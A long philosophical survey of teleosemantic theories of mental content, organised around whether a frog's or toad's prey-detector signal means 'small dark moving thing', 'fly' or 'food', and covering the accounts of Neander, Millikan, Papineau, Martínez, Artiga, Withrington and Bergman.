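Ewert defines prey by the shapes that toads turn towards, and cardboard counts as prey under this definition, so his name for the cells, "prey detectors", does not support the content "food". He avoids "worm detectors" because the cells prefer wormlike objects but also respond to others.

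### How the toad sees and why it snaps

Neander's first reason for tying content to the causes of the signal is that content should help scientists explain perception. Vision scientists try to explain how a brain gets from a pattern of light to the shapes, sizes and movements of objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainstream theories hold that a visual system represents an object's hidden properties only after its visible ones. Under a theory that ties content to benefit, the toad's perception can represent only food, without first representing visible properties.

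In Collier's account of the toad, three kinds of cell in the retina feed two kinds of cell in the brain. One of these excites the T5.2 cells and the other inhibits them, which together make the T5.2 cells sensitive to things shaped and moving like worms. Nothing in this circuit tests whether the object is edible, so "small, elongated and moving lengthwise" describes what the circuit computes, and "prey" does not.

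But Collier thinks content should also explain behaviour, and that the content Neander proposes does this badly. If someone looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella, we explain this by saying they think it will rain, because an umbrella is useful only in the rain. Snapping is useful only when there is prey, so "small, elongated and moving lengthwise" seems to leave out the purpose of the snap. Collier concludes that the state has both contents.

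Neander's theory can explain why toads snap without assuming that they also represent food. Toads snap at wormlike things because enough of those things were prey in the past. Whether this explanation is sufficient depends on whether a toad needs a reason for snapping the way a person has a reason for taking an umbrella. For an animal that also snaps at cardboard, it is hard to see what representing food would explain that the history does not.

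### Mistakes made by healthy animals

Bergman reports Neander's other reason, a 1995 argument that high content makes the frog wrong too often. If R means "food", a frog is mistaken every time it snaps at a pellet or a speck, even though every part of it has worked as designed. Neander found it strange to call this an error. She accepted that people often make mistakes when nothing is wrong with their brains, but she attributed this to learning and inference, since a person can reason well and still reach a false conclusion. The frog's response is presumably hard-wired, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

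One answer is that a state can be false even if nothing has malfunctioned, because many functions depend on outside conditions. Most sperm cells never reach an egg, and usually nothing is wrong with them, but reaching an egg is still their function. Similarly, a frog's eyes and brain may work properly when the object in front of it is a pellet rather than food. If R is supposed to occur only when food is present, then it has occurred when it was not supposed to, whether or not the frog malfunctioned.

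Visual illusions support the same point without assuming high content. White paper looks white in both sunlight and a dim room, although it sends far less light to the eye in the room, an effect psychologists call colour constancy. Balthazar illustrates it with a simple rule that researchers once proposed, in which the visual system treats the brightest patch in view as white and judges the others by comparison. For example, a white surface that reflects all the light falling on it might sit beside a grey one that reflects half.

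| Lighting | Light from the white surface | Light from the grey surface | Surface that looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, strength 6 | 6 | 3 | the white one |
| Even, strength 3 | 3 | 1.5 | the white one |
| Uneven, 3 on the white and 9 on the grey | 3 | 4.5 | the grey one |

In the last row the viewer is wrong about a visible property, the kind Neander thinks perception represents. Yet the visual system has followed the same rule as before, and nothing in it has broken. Real visual systems use more complicated rules, but these also go wrong when the lighting is unusual enough.

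Neander could call this kind of processing a form of inference. Hermann von Helmholtz spoke of "unconscious inference" in vision in the nineteenth century. But then the toad makes inferences too, because its brain judges an object's real size by allowing for distance. Ewert adds that it can do this only within limits, so a healthy toad can misjudge size.

Healthy animals can therefore make mistakes whether the content is low or high. In the earlier example of a hundred signals, the frog is wrong twice if R means "small dark moving thing" and forty times if it means "food". Forty mistakes is a lot, but it is not absurd for a signal whose false alarms do little harm, so the argument from error supports Neander only weakly.

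### From the worm to the retina

Bergman's main worry about Neander's theory is the distality problem, that it leads to contents even lower than the ones Neander wanted. Neander accepts in her 2017 book that if selection favoured a system for doing one thing by doing another, the system has both functions. Her theory therefore seems to make T5.2 firing about the pattern on the toad's retina as well as about the worm.

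Neander's test for D and Q does not help, because it compares two properties of one thing, and the worm and the pattern on the retina are two different things. Extending the test to cover them would exclude the worm. The toad's cells should fire when it is shown a film of a worm, which produces the pattern without a worm, and should not fire when a real worm is in the dark, where there is no pattern. Neander excluded "food" by the same kind of reasoning.

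Perception cannot in general be about the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of seeing a chair across the room. You see it as a solid object some distance away. If you saw it only as a pattern of light, you would not walk over to sit on it.

Neander replied with a rule that relies on the direction of causes:

1. The worm causes a pattern of light, the light causes a pattern on the retina, and this pattern causes activity in the optic nerve and then in the T5.2 cells.
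2. An effect carries information about its cause, but the cause does not carry information about its effect. The pattern on the retina carries information about the worm, and the worm carries none about the pattern.
3. If a mechanism has the function of responding to two links in such a chain, the content is the link that the other carries information about.
4. The worm therefore wins against the light, the retina and the nerve.

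The rule chooses only between things that the mechanism has the function of responding to. The content is therefore not the egg from which the worm hatched, unless selection also favoured toads for responding to eggs. This gives Neander a reason to place the content beyond the retina that does not depend on what the animal can learn.

The philosopher Peter Schulte showed in 2018 that the rule can assign a content too far removed from the feature the detector responds to. In his example, which Garson retells, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, and they evolved to snap at these insects only when the insects are red. The toad's visual system has the function of responding to potassium-rich insects, which it does by responding to red ones. Eating potassium causes the redness, so the redness carries information about the potassium. By Neander's rule, the toad's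 visual signal means "potassium-rich snack".

Neander wanted perceptual states to represent visible properties, and potassium is hidden inside the insect. Her rule avoids this problem for ordinary flies, because being nourishing is not what makes a fly small and dark. But wherever a hidden property causes a visible one and selection favoured responding to both, her rule makes the hidden property the content, though it was meant to pick out the visible one. Neander could change the rule or accept that perception sometimes represents hidden properties, which would weaken her case that content should fit the way vision scientists explain seeing.

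### One object, many patterns

Schulte kept Neander's view that content depends on the producer but gave a different account of how content comes to be about the object. His account relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perceptual state the same while the stimulation of the senses varies. In his example, which Balthazar quotes, a toad's T5.2 cells respond to an elongated object one centimetre high both when it is far away, with a retinal image 2 degrees high, and when it is close, with an image 32 degrees high. By geometry, those distances are about 29 centimetres and less than 2 centimetres.

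Schulte concludes that no single type of retinal pattern normally causes the T5.2 firing. In this debate, a normal cause is the kind that operated in the past cases that led selection to favour the mechanism. Only the object was present in all those cases, so the firing is about the object.

Ewert's recordings support the claim about size. His group varied the size of a square and its distance from freely moving toads, and found that cells in the tectum responded to its real size, while cells in the retina responded to the size of its image. Earlier experiments on paralysed toads had found that both kinds of cell responded to image size. The toad's movement may partly explain the difference, since toads judge distance partly by how near and far things shift relative to each other as they move.

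Schulte added two conditions. The first is that the content must be the most natural normal cause, meaning the one least like a list. This rules out a long list of retinal patterns, "this one or that one or that one", as the content of the firing, even though some pattern on the list was present every time. The second is that, when several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate one. For the potassium insects, redness is more immediate than potassium, so the signal means "red speck".

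Garson objects that constancy mechanisms are only one way for a state to be about a distant object, as Schulte wants. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in 1986 that a state can be about a distant object if the animal has several routes for detecting it. If the sight of a rattlesnake and the sound of its rattle both produce the same state in a kangaroo rat, the state is no more about the image than about the sound, and the natural candidate for what it is about is the snake. Constancy mechanisms provide many routes within one sense, but Dretske's argument works just as well for routes through different senses. Garson complains that Schulte uses this general argument without justifying the restriction to constancy mechanisms.

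Garson also thinks the naturalness requirement is ad hoc, added because the theory gave the wrong answer. Dretske dealt with the list of patterns by pointing out that some animals keep learning new signs. A rat might learn to recognise a rattlesnake by smell as well, so no fixed list covers everything that can produce the state. Garson says the potassium case belongs to the vertical problem, since everyone agrees that the signal is about the insect. He recommends adding Dretske's solution to Neander's theory.

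Dretske admitted that his solution does not work for an organism with only one way of detecting something. His example was a bacterium that uses tiny internal magnets to swim down to mud with little oxygen. If we hold a magnet nearby, we can lead the bacterium upward to its death, but we cannot say whether its internal magnets have misrepresented the direction of the mud or correctly represented the local direction of magnetic north.

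The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an objection from Barry Loewer, who pointed out that learning ends at death, so the list of signs is eventually complete. Garson's version of the theory can answer that the mechanism common to the species has the function of responding to whatever signs a rat happens to learn, rather than to any one rat's list.

Garson's recommendation may not preserve Neander's low content. Toads prefer worms to anti-worms as soon as they metamorphose, without practice, but experience can alter this preference. Ewert reports that feeding toads by hand weakens it, and toads can come to treat large moving things, such as the hand, as prey. If learning widens the range of things that trigger the toad's prey signal, the triggers no longer share a small, elongated shape, but they do share a connection with food. The reasoning Dretske used to get from the rattle and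 the image to the snake would then make the signal's content "prey" rather than the worm's shape.

Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that Garson's criticisms miss the mark, and he stood by his own solution.

Balthazar raises a difficulty about constancy itself. In the two evenly lit rows of the table, the light from the white surface falls from 6 to 3, so no fixed amount of light was present both times. But the white surface was the brightest patch in view both times. Being the brightest patch is a single property of the light reaching the eye rather than a list, and it was present whenever the viewer correctly saw white. Schulte could insist that whiteness is more natural, but Balthazar argues from the chemistry of colour that this would not save the theory.

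The same worry applies to the toad. Its brain has to work out an object's real size from cues, and Ewert's list of these includes movement and the focusing of the lens. Some combination of the image and these cues, however complicated, must have been present whenever the toad got the size right other than by luck. Schulte's argument does show that the firing is not about any simple pattern on the retina. To exclude the complicated ones, he has to rely on his requirement of naturalness, which Garson called ad hoc.

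Balthazar also points out that constancy helps separate correlated causes only if it was used in the past. Suppose a species could recognise an object in many kinds of light, but its ancestors lived where the light never changed. The object and one pattern of light would then always have occurred together, so both would count as normal causes.

Theories that drop selected functions and rely on information alone also have trouble here. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that recent versions assign content to the wrong link in the chain.

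### Properties that no ancestor met

Neander's theory also has to account for animals' ability to perceive properties that none of their ancestors encountered. The theory ties the content of a perceptual state to what past mechanisms responded to. But if a factory produced a dye in a shade that had never existed before, people would see it at once. No visual system could have gained the function of responding to that shade by responding to it in the past.

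The philosopher Fabian Hundertmark pressed this objection while accepting much of Neander's theory. Neander had suggested an answer based on second-order similarity, where relations between representations match relations between the things represented. For example, a new shade between two familiar greens would produce a state between the states for those greens. Hundertmark rejected this answer, along with one inspired by Millikan that appeals to simplicity.

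Hundertmark's own solution is to equate functions with the manifestations of dispositions that made a difference to evolutionary success. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions, as a glass tends to break when dropped. Our ancestors' eyes responded to shades across a whole range, and this general disposition helped them survive. Seeing the new shade manifests the same disposition, so it can be part of the function even though it has never happened before.

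This keeps the link between function and past success, but it makes the content depend on which disposition the ancestors had. A toad that responds to any small elongated moving thing and a toad that responds only to edible ones would have the same history in a place where all such things were edible. If both then saw a strip of cardboard, only the first toad would turn towards it. We could not work out which toad we had from a list of its past meals, so we would have to show it the cardboard, as Ewert did.

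## Second view: the content is the condition that made the response succeed

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the consumer, the system that uses a signal. In the frog, the consumer controls the tongue, so she takes the signal to be about the condition under which firing the tongue feeds the frog in the way it fed the frog's ancestors. The signal's cause plays no part in fixing its content. On her theory, a toad that snaps at cardboard has a false signal because it gets no meal, whereas Neander holds that the toad has made no mistake.

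### From the response to the content

David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) states the idea in a general form. Suppose a consumer whose biological purpose is to bring about an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures B leads to E. His example is the vervet monkey, which has separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that hear it are the consumers. They run into the trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Looking up protects a monkey from eagles, so the eagle call means "eagle".

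The eagle call would still mean "eagle" if clouds and low-flying aeroplanes caused most of the calls. Papineau imagines monkeys so cautious that nearly all their eagle calls are false alarms, and explains why selection might favour them. If a monkey loses, say, 1 point for a needless glance and 1,000 for an unnoticed eagle, then looking up is worthwhile even when only one call in 500 is true. The other 499 glances help no monkey, so they are not part of what the call is for. A frog's snaps at specks are false alarms of the same kind, and Millikan can accept a great many of them.

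Millikan still needs a rule for deciding which of the conditions behind a past success count. She uses the notion of a Normal explanation, capitalized to mark a technical sense. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) explains that a condition is Normal if it is of the same type as conditions that helped explain the successes of a mechanism's ancestors. It need not be common. A complete Normal explanation of how hearts do their job would mention blood, vessels and electrical impulses, but also steady gravity. Millikan uses the least detailed explanation that still shows how the mechanism did its job, mentioning only conditions that held in as many of the past successes as possible. This is meant to exclude gravity and other background conditions.

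For the frog, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The tongue mechanism has the function of catching what feeds the frog.
2. In the past, snapping at a position x fed the frog when there was food at x.
3. The least detailed explanation of those meals mentions food, but not the colour or movement of the thing.
4. The visual system has the function of producing R when that condition holds.
5. So R means "there is food at x".

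In 1990 Millikan described the condition as the presence of "an edible bug", but by 1991 she had changed this to "frog food". The change follows from her theory, because bugs helped the frog only by nourishing it. R is therefore true when the frog sees the dangled meat from the 1959 experiments and false when it sees a pellet.

Her theory also explains why R is not about the frog's retina. The pattern on the retina helped the frog eat by producing the signal, but Artiga says in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that we should take the signal as given and ask what else had to be true for the response to succeed. Once the tongue is moving, there has to be a fly in front of it, and the image on the retina makes no further difference. Neander needed an extra rule about the direction of causation to get this result.

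Millikan returned to the example late in her career, in "Teleosemantics and the Frogs" (online 2023; *Mind and Language*, 2024). According to the philosopher Esteban Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, she tentatively suggests there that the frog's state may represent an affordance, an opportunity for action that the surroundings offer, rather than a small moving object, a fly or food. The affordance would be for "catching and swallowing", because no consumer in the frog uses information about what the thing is. Withrington doubts that this can replace her earlier answer. A frog can catch and swallow a pellet, so the signal would be true of pellets, and the frog would be wrong only about things like a moving dot on a screen. If Millikan excludes pellets because they do not nourish, then the content involves food again.

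On Millikan's theory, what sets a signal off does not determine what it represents, so an animal can represent things it cannot detect. Paul Pietroski challenged this in 1992 with imaginary creatures called kimus, whose only enemies, the snorfs, hunt them at dawn. A mutation makes one kimu able to see red and inclined to approach it. It climbs hills at dawn to see more of the red sunrise, and the trait spreads because snorfs are bad at climbing. By Millikan's account, the state that red things cause in a kimu means something like "no snorfs here", and she accepts this. Pietroski objected that nothing in a kimu's behaviour suggests it can tell where snorfs are.

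Papineau replies that people who share Pietroski's reaction are probably imagining kimus with general-purpose eyesight. If seeing red also helped a kimu find apples and avoid blood, the presence of something red would be the condition behind all these successes, and the state would mean "red". If the state only ever moves the kimu out of danger, he sees nothing odd in the content "no snorfs here". The frog's signal is like this simpler kimu's state, since it serves only to catch prey.

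### The hoverfly's mate

If content can include conditions that the animal cannot detect, it is hard to say which of those conditions to leave out. Neander raised this objection in 1995, using the male hoverfly as an example. The fly has a detector that fires when a shadow of a certain shape crosses his retina at a certain speed. He then darts in a direction that depends on the shadow's speed and angle, and often enough he reaches a female. Millikan took the detector to represent female hoverflies.

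But the detector exists today because some of those chases left descendants, and a chase could do so only if the female was fertile, she escaped bats long enough to lay her eggs, the eggs hatched, and the offspring were fertile too. By Millikan's own standard, then, the detector seems to mean "fertile female who will survive to lay eggs that hatch into fertile offspring", and a male who chases an infertile female has misrepresented her.

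The same reasoning applies to the frog. The flies that helped its ancestors were not poisonous, and no predator ate those ancestors during the meal. Martínez calls this the output problem and notes that it can take two forms. If the list of conditions is finite, the frog's signal has one definite but implausible content, something like "there is something good for digestive systems here". If the list is infinite, the signal has no definite content.

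Asking for the least detailed explanation does not solve the problem. Artiga grants that this requirement excludes steady gravity from the explanation, and that one might treat the absence of poison as the absence of an obstacle, not as a cause. But the frog succeeded partly because the fly was nourishing, small and nearby and contained certain proteins, so a good explanation could mention any of these facts.

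Millikan replied that a representation also has a producer, which must have some normal way of making the signal correspond to its content. For the detector to represent fertile females, the male's visual system would have to respond to signs of fertility, and it encounters none. She supported this by claiming that the detector's firing makes it more likely that a hoverfly casting a shadow is female, but no more likely that a female casting one is fertile.

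As an invented example, suppose 1,000 things fly past the male hoverfly: 100 females, 100 other males and 800 other things. The detector fires for 90 of the females, 30 of the males and 40 of the other things, or 160 times in all. Ninety of the 100 females are fertile. The detector cannot tell which, so it fires for 90% of the fertile ones too, which is 81.

| What we already know | What we ask | Chance before the detector fires | Chance after it fires |
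|---|---|---|---|
| It is a hoverfly | Is it female? | 50% | 75% |
| It is a hoverfly | Is it a fertile female? | 45% | 67.5% |
| It is a female hoverfly | Is she fertile? | 90% | 90% |
| Nothing | Is it a fertile female? | 9% | 51% |

Millikan notes that the detector's firing raises the chance that a hoverfly is female from 50 to 75 per cent but leaves the chance that a female is fertile at 90 per cent. Martínez replies that she asks the first question about all hoverflies and the second only about females. Among all hoverflies, firing raises the chance of a fertile female by the same factor as the chance of a female, one and a half. The detector also meets his definition of indicating fertile females, because it is on for 90 per cent of them and only 16 per cent of things overall, and this difference is not accidental. Millikan is right that the firing adds nothing about fertility beyond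 what it adds about sex. But to use this as a rule, she would need a reason to ask about fertility only among females, rather than among all hoverflies as she does for sex.

Millikan suggested to Martínez that she could accept "fertile female" as the content and add nothing further, since the detector surely carries no information about whether the female will be eaten. He replied that it does, because the number of predators stays fairly steady and most fertile females survive to reproduce. If 72 of the 100 females are fertile and will survive, the detector fires for about 65 of them, still 90 per cent. The figure stays at 90 per cent however many conditions we add, provided they make no difference to the detector. Only the requirement that the connection be no accident could stop us from adding more. Martínez thinks it eventually does, but only once the content is too specific to be plausible.

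Withrington adds that Millikan applies her requirement inconsistently. Millikan accepts that kimus represent the absence of snorfs, which they cannot detect, but denies that hoverflies represent fertility on the grounds that they cannot detect it.

### What one mechanism does by itself

Papineau tries to stop the series by looking at the consumer. He borrows Neander's idea of a component's specific function, which is the most immediate effect the component has the function of producing when we treat it as a single unit within a larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. It also has the function of circulating oxygen, but it shares that function with the lungs. If the lungs fail, oxygen stops circulating even though the heart is still pumping blood.

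On Papineau's account, desires have specific functions too. The function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire fulfils it even if a diseased stomach makes the water useless. A belief that guides drinking is therefore about water, not survival. Frogs probably have no desires of this kind. He cites evidence that separate visual channels guide a frog's snapping, its steering around obstacles and its jumps away from looming threats, and that damage to its visual system can abolish one of these abilities and leave the others intact.

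He therefore applies the idea directly to the frog's prey-catching system, which turns the head and fires the tongue. This system catches insects so that the frog can swallow them, absorb their nutrients and reproduce. If the swallowing mechanism or the stomach is faulty, the prey-catching system has still done its part. Its specific function is to catch insects, and the signal that guides it means "flying insect in such-and-such a direction". By the same reasoning, a mate-chasing system would have done its part when it reached an infertile female, so the hoverfly's detector could mean simply "female".

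In 2003 Papineau argued that the content of the frog's signal was indeterminate, because the signal belongs just as much to the larger system that gets insects into the stomach, and to the still larger one that digests them. He now answers this objection by looking at how we divide such systems into parts. We can divide the stomach-filling system into a part that catches and a part that swallows without mentioning the signal. We need to mention it only when we divide the catching part further, so the signal is a component of the catching part.

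Bergman doubts that the restriction holds. Papineau can leave digestion out of the content because the stomach takes care of it, but no other system in the frog has the job of making sure that insects are safe to eat. A frog that catches a poisonous insect gets no benefit, so Bergman asks why the specific function is to catch flying insects rather than flying insects that are not poisonous.

Papineau's argument also has a gap at the lower end of the series. When a frog catches a speck of dirt, its prey-catching system has located, aimed at and hit a small dark moving thing. The system has failed only if its job was to catch insects rather than small dark moving things. Papineau says its job was to catch insects, because catching specks brings no advantage. But catching an insect brings no advantage either if the frog cannot digest it, and he does not conclude that the system's job includes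 digestion. He rules out specks by appealing to benefit and nutrients by appealing to the division of labour, and it is not clear that he can apply each consideration only where it supports his view.

### One content from many properties

Martínez proposes building a single content from all the properties in the series, because he thinks it is a mistake to look for the one correct property. A detector like the frog's can spread only if visible properties, such as being small and dark, keep occurring together with useful ones, such as being nourishing. Something must also keep them together long enough for selection to act. In a pond where flies are the only prey, the flies' reproduction does this, since small, dark, nourishing flies have offspring like themselves.

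He combines this with a theory of natural kinds from the philosopher Richard Boyd. On Boyd's view, many kinds are homeostatic property clusters, groups of properties that often occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. A member of the kind can lack some of the properties. Boyd also expected a cluster to matter to some branch of science, but a theory of content cannot assume scientists' purposes, because purposes already have content. Martínez requires instead that the clustering help to explain why selection favoured the detector. His recipe then works as follows:

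1. Start with some of the properties that explain why selection favoured the detector. One visible property and one useful property are enough.
2. Find the mechanism that kept those properties together on the occasions that mattered for selection.
3. Add every other property that this mechanism keeps together with them.
4. If several mechanisms qualify, choose the one whose cluster lies inside the clusters of all the others.
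5. The content is that a member of the resulting kind is present.

Adding the extra properties removes the need to choose a starting point. Whether we begin with "dark" and "nourishing" or with "moving" and "not poisonous", we arrive at the reproduction of flies, and so the same cluster. The fourth step guards against mechanisms that are too large. Martínez gives the example of the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the whole Earth as one self-regulating system. He rejects the hypothesis, but if it were true, the Earth would be a mechanism that keeps peaches and an iron-nickel core together, and a creature that detects peaches would represent far too much.

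For the frog that eats only flies, the cluster includes being small, dark, moving, nourishing and not poisonous, along with having the DNA of a fly. We call this kind "fly", so R means "there is a fly at x". R is false if the thing at x is a pellet or a piece of dangled meat. The conditions that caused trouble for Millikan and Papineau are now typical properties of flies, not separate requirements. A frog that eats a poisoned fly has had bad luck but has not misrepresented anything, because a poisoned fly is still a fly, just as an infertile female hoverfly is still a female hoverfly.

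Martínez can also use the recipe to answer the objection that "fly" cannot be the content because frogs would have done as well on other small, dark, equally nourishing insects. The reply is that content depends on what actually held the properties together in the pond, not on what else could have done so. An awkward consequence is that two populations of identical frogs, one raised on flies and the other on equally nourishing small dark beetles, would have signals with different contents, although no frog could tell the difference. A teleosemanticist can probably accept this, since the theory already makes content depend on history.

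Martínez also considers whether a cluster could be the content of a state. He argues that describing a state's content gives a compressed explanation of why the state exists, and that "fly" does this well because the reproduction of flies made it possible for the frog to have a working detector.

Martínez's recipe is harder to apply to a mixed diet. Ewert's toads eat beetles, woodlice and millipedes, which reproduce separately, so no single species' reproduction explains most of the meals. A mechanism broad enough to cover them all may bring in animals that toads never eat. Martínez admits that there may not always be a smallest cluster to choose, and that he has no finished account of how to separate the reproduction of hoverflies from the mechanisms it depends on, such as those that keep oxygen in the air. He suggests using an asymmetry, since oxygen-rich air is more likely given a hoverfly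 than a hoverfly is given oxygen-rich air.

Artiga raises two further problems. First, because Martínez does not use the consumer to fix content, nothing in his recipe excludes the pattern of light on the retina, which also regularly accompanied the flies, so the resulting cluster could be an odd mixture of insect and image. Second, some things that animals seem to represent, such as redness, are probably not clusters at all. Martínez would have to show that they are, or accept a different theory of content for them. He could do the latter, since he offers his recipe only as a sufficient condition, but he would then have solved the problem for only some representations.

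### The property that explains the others

Artiga keeps Millikan's consumer but replaces the cluster with an explanatory relation. His example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that fire only when a target about one or two degrees across moves in a certain direction through the right part of the visual field. Their firing steers the dragonfly onto a course that ends in a catch about 95 per cent of the time. He starts with the simplifying assumption that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes.

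His explanation-based teleosemantics assigns content in two steps to a state that passes between a producer and a consumer. The first step lists the properties that tend to occur together and that the least detailed Normal explanation of the consumer's successes has to mention. For the dragonfly, these include being a mosquito, being small, flying, being nourishing and not being poisonous. The list leaves out the pattern on the retina because Millikan's theory has already excluded it. The second step picks the property that best explains why the others on the list occur together, and that property is the content.

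To compare them, Artiga counts how many of the other properties each one explains. Being a mosquito explains why the thing has wings, why it is small and why it is nourishing. Neither being small nor being nourishing explains any of the other properties. He compares this to cystic fibrosis, which explains why its patients often have both inflamed lungs and reduced fertility, while neither symptom explains the disease. He concludes that the dragonfly's neurons represent a mosquito. "Bug" does worse than "mosquito" because many bugs have no wings, so being a bug does not explain why the thing flies. Artiga treats these explanatory relations as facts that hold whether or not anyone knows of them, so his theory does not presuppose minds.

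His theory covers cases that are awkward for Martínez's. Honeybees collect water to cool their hives, and they succeed because water is liquid and cools the hive as it evaporates. Being H2O explains both properties, so the bees represent water, whether or not water is a homeostatic cluster. If redness is the only property that explains a consumer's success, the state represents redness. For a frog that eats only flies, the content is "fly", as it was on the cluster recipe, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has falsely represented that a fly is present.

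Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains wings and nourishment as well as being a mosquito does, and neither explains the other. Artiga accepts that the content is then a list, "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper" and so on, and says that "bug" would be a roughly accurate summary. But if the content is a list, a frog that caught a new, equally nourishing insect would misrepresent it, because no ancestor had eaten that species. "Food" and "small dark moving thing" both avoid this odd result.

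The mixed diet also raises a question about the first step. Millikan's least detailed explanation includes conditions that were the same in as many past successes as possible. If some of the frog's meals were flies and others were beetles, their common condition is being food, so "fly" and "beetle" may never become candidates. The remaining candidates are being small, being nourishing and not being poisonous, none of which explains the others. Artiga says that when no property explains the rest, the content includes them all, which brings back the long combined content his theory was supposed to avoid.

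### Conditions that also set off the signal

Another repair combines Millikan's condition with one from Neander. Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, requires a signal's content to be both a condition on which the consumer's past successes depended and a cause of the signal on those occasions. Several candidates usually pass both tests, so he chooses the one that most directly explains the benefit to the animal.

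| Candidate | Did past success depend on it? | Did it set off the signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Food | yes | no |
| Fly | yes | yes |
| Small moving object | yes | yes |
| Small moving image on the retina | yes | yes |

The frog's signal does not mean "food", because being nourishing does not make the detector fire, and a frog will starve among motionless food. According to Withrington, the signal means "fly", or more generally "prey", because the small dark shape moves as it does only when a living fly is moving it. By the same reasoning, the content of the hoverfly's signal does not include fertility, since its detector fires no more readily for fertile females than for others. Kimus represent red things rather than the absence of snorfs, because that absence does not cause their state.

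In a later paper, Withrington extends the theory to animal communication. Common marmosets give a particular call when they see insects but not fruit, and those that hear it search for insects. Vervet monkeys have a call for leopards. The calls mean "insects" and "leopard", as the biologists who study them say, because neither protein nor a leopard's hunger sets them off. On a theory based on benefit alone, the marmosets' call would mean "protein", since insects matter to them as a source of protein. The vervets' call would mean "hungry leopard or leopard with cubs", since running from a leopard helps a vervet only if the leopard is hungry or has cubs to feed.

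Withrington treats such descriptions as evidence. Philosophers often judge a theory of content by whether its results sound right, but they disagree about what sounds right. To explain what animals do, biologists who study behaviour need to describe them as recognising prey, predators and mates, and these descriptions do not depend on any philosophical theory. Ewert, for instance, wrote of a toad interpreting a dummy "as a prey animal". This is good evidence that "nutritious" is too high-level a description of the content, but weaker evidence against Neander, because cardboard counted as prey under Ewert's definition.

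The harder question for Withrington is which causes of the signal count. He counts the living fly because it moves the dark shape that the frog sees. But a hungry leopard gets up and hunts, which makes it easier for a monkey to see, so its hunger may also help set off the call. He could answer that monkeys also call when they see a well-fed leopard, so they are not responding to hunger. But frogs also snap at dangled meat, and he still counts the fly.

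Schulte's red insects raise a similar difficulty. Toads need the potassium in these insects, but the potassium also makes the insects red, and the red colour sets off the signal. Potassium therefore meets both of Withrington's conditions and ranks above "insect", so the signal would mean "potassium-rich", even though a toad cannot tell potassium from red paint.

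## Third view: there is no single correct answer

Neander and Millikan disagree about what the frog's signal means, but both assume that it means one thing. Some philosophers reject that assumption in different ways. Bergman holds that a simple signal can be indeterminate between a few contents, although most human beliefs are not. Collier holds that the toad's signal has two contents and that biologists need both. Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, argues that no brain state has a precise content, not even the states behind human thought. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue similarly about AI systems and conclude that training need not give them a precise goal.

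### A short list of meanings

Bergman calls his view indeterminacy realism. Basic teleosemantics leaves the frog's signal with several contents, and he takes this to be a fact about the frog, not a defect in the theory. Dretske in 1986, Papineau in 1998 and the philosopher Nicholas Shea in 2018 had suggested something similar without arguing for it at length.

A theory that allows several meanings might allow any meaning. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a problem of this kind about words. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57. Your past answers fit the rule "add", but they also fit the rule "add if both numbers are below 57, otherwise answer 5". If meaning something by a word is just going on as before, nothing in your past rules out the second rule. Fodor adapted this problem to attack teleosemantics.

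Bergman agrees that such unlimited freedom would destroy meaning but, like Millikan, denies that teleosemantics leads to it. The rule for using a signal must help explain why the signal's ancestors succeeded. No frog ever gained anything from a pellet or a distant helicopter, so neither is a candidate for the signal's meaning. This leaves a short list of candidates, ranging from "small dark moving thing" to "food".

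In 2021 he compared this to vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but calling a man with a full head of hair bald is plainly wrong, and people use the word without trouble. He also imagined a sentence whose meaning is indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there". A talking frog that heard it could still work out what to do.

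The list stays short only if new cases must resemble the old ones in a natural way, an assumption Bergman brings out in a 2024 paper. Without it, the content could follow a pattern like this one: before some future date, the frog catches an insect and digests it, and after that date, it catches a pellet and a researcher rewards it with food. Every ancestral meal came before the date and so fits the pattern, which means that "an insect before the date or a pellet after it" seems to qualify as a content. Bergman's requirement excludes it, but he leaves "natural" unanalysed, on the grounds that philosophers need the notion for many other purposes. Schulte's account of the toad also relies on naturalness, a requirement that Garson called ad hoc.

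The 2024 paper also gives up the comparison with vagueness. If "my mother is tall" worked like the frog's signal, it would have a set of precise contents, such as "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm" and "at least 180.1 cm". But the set would have to start and stop at particular heights, and "tall" has no such sharp boundaries. Giving the sentence several sets would not help, because if it met the conditions for having the contents P and Q, and also for having Q and R, it would have all three.

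Bergman now prefers an account of vagueness drawn from Millikan. On this account, a word like "tall" works when the person is close enough to a clear case for the word to be useful. "Close enough" is itself vague, so for any exact height, it is unsettled whether that height is the cut-off. Nothing is unsettled in this way for the frog, because its signal definitely meets the condition for each content on the list. The vagueness of ordinary words therefore no longer shows that the frog's kind of indeterminacy is harmless.

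### What the theorists disagree about

Bergman has a separate argument for his view, which develops a sketch by Papineau. Specialists disagree both about which theory is best and about which answer a good theory should give for the frog, so they have no agreed result to test theories against. The disagreement has limits, since nobody defends "pellet", but two general ideas about content favor different answers. If content should make sense of what an animal does, "food" is better, since snapping at food is sensible. If it should reflect what the animal can tell apart, "small dark moving thing" is better. Nobody has found a neutral way to weigh these ideas, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer.

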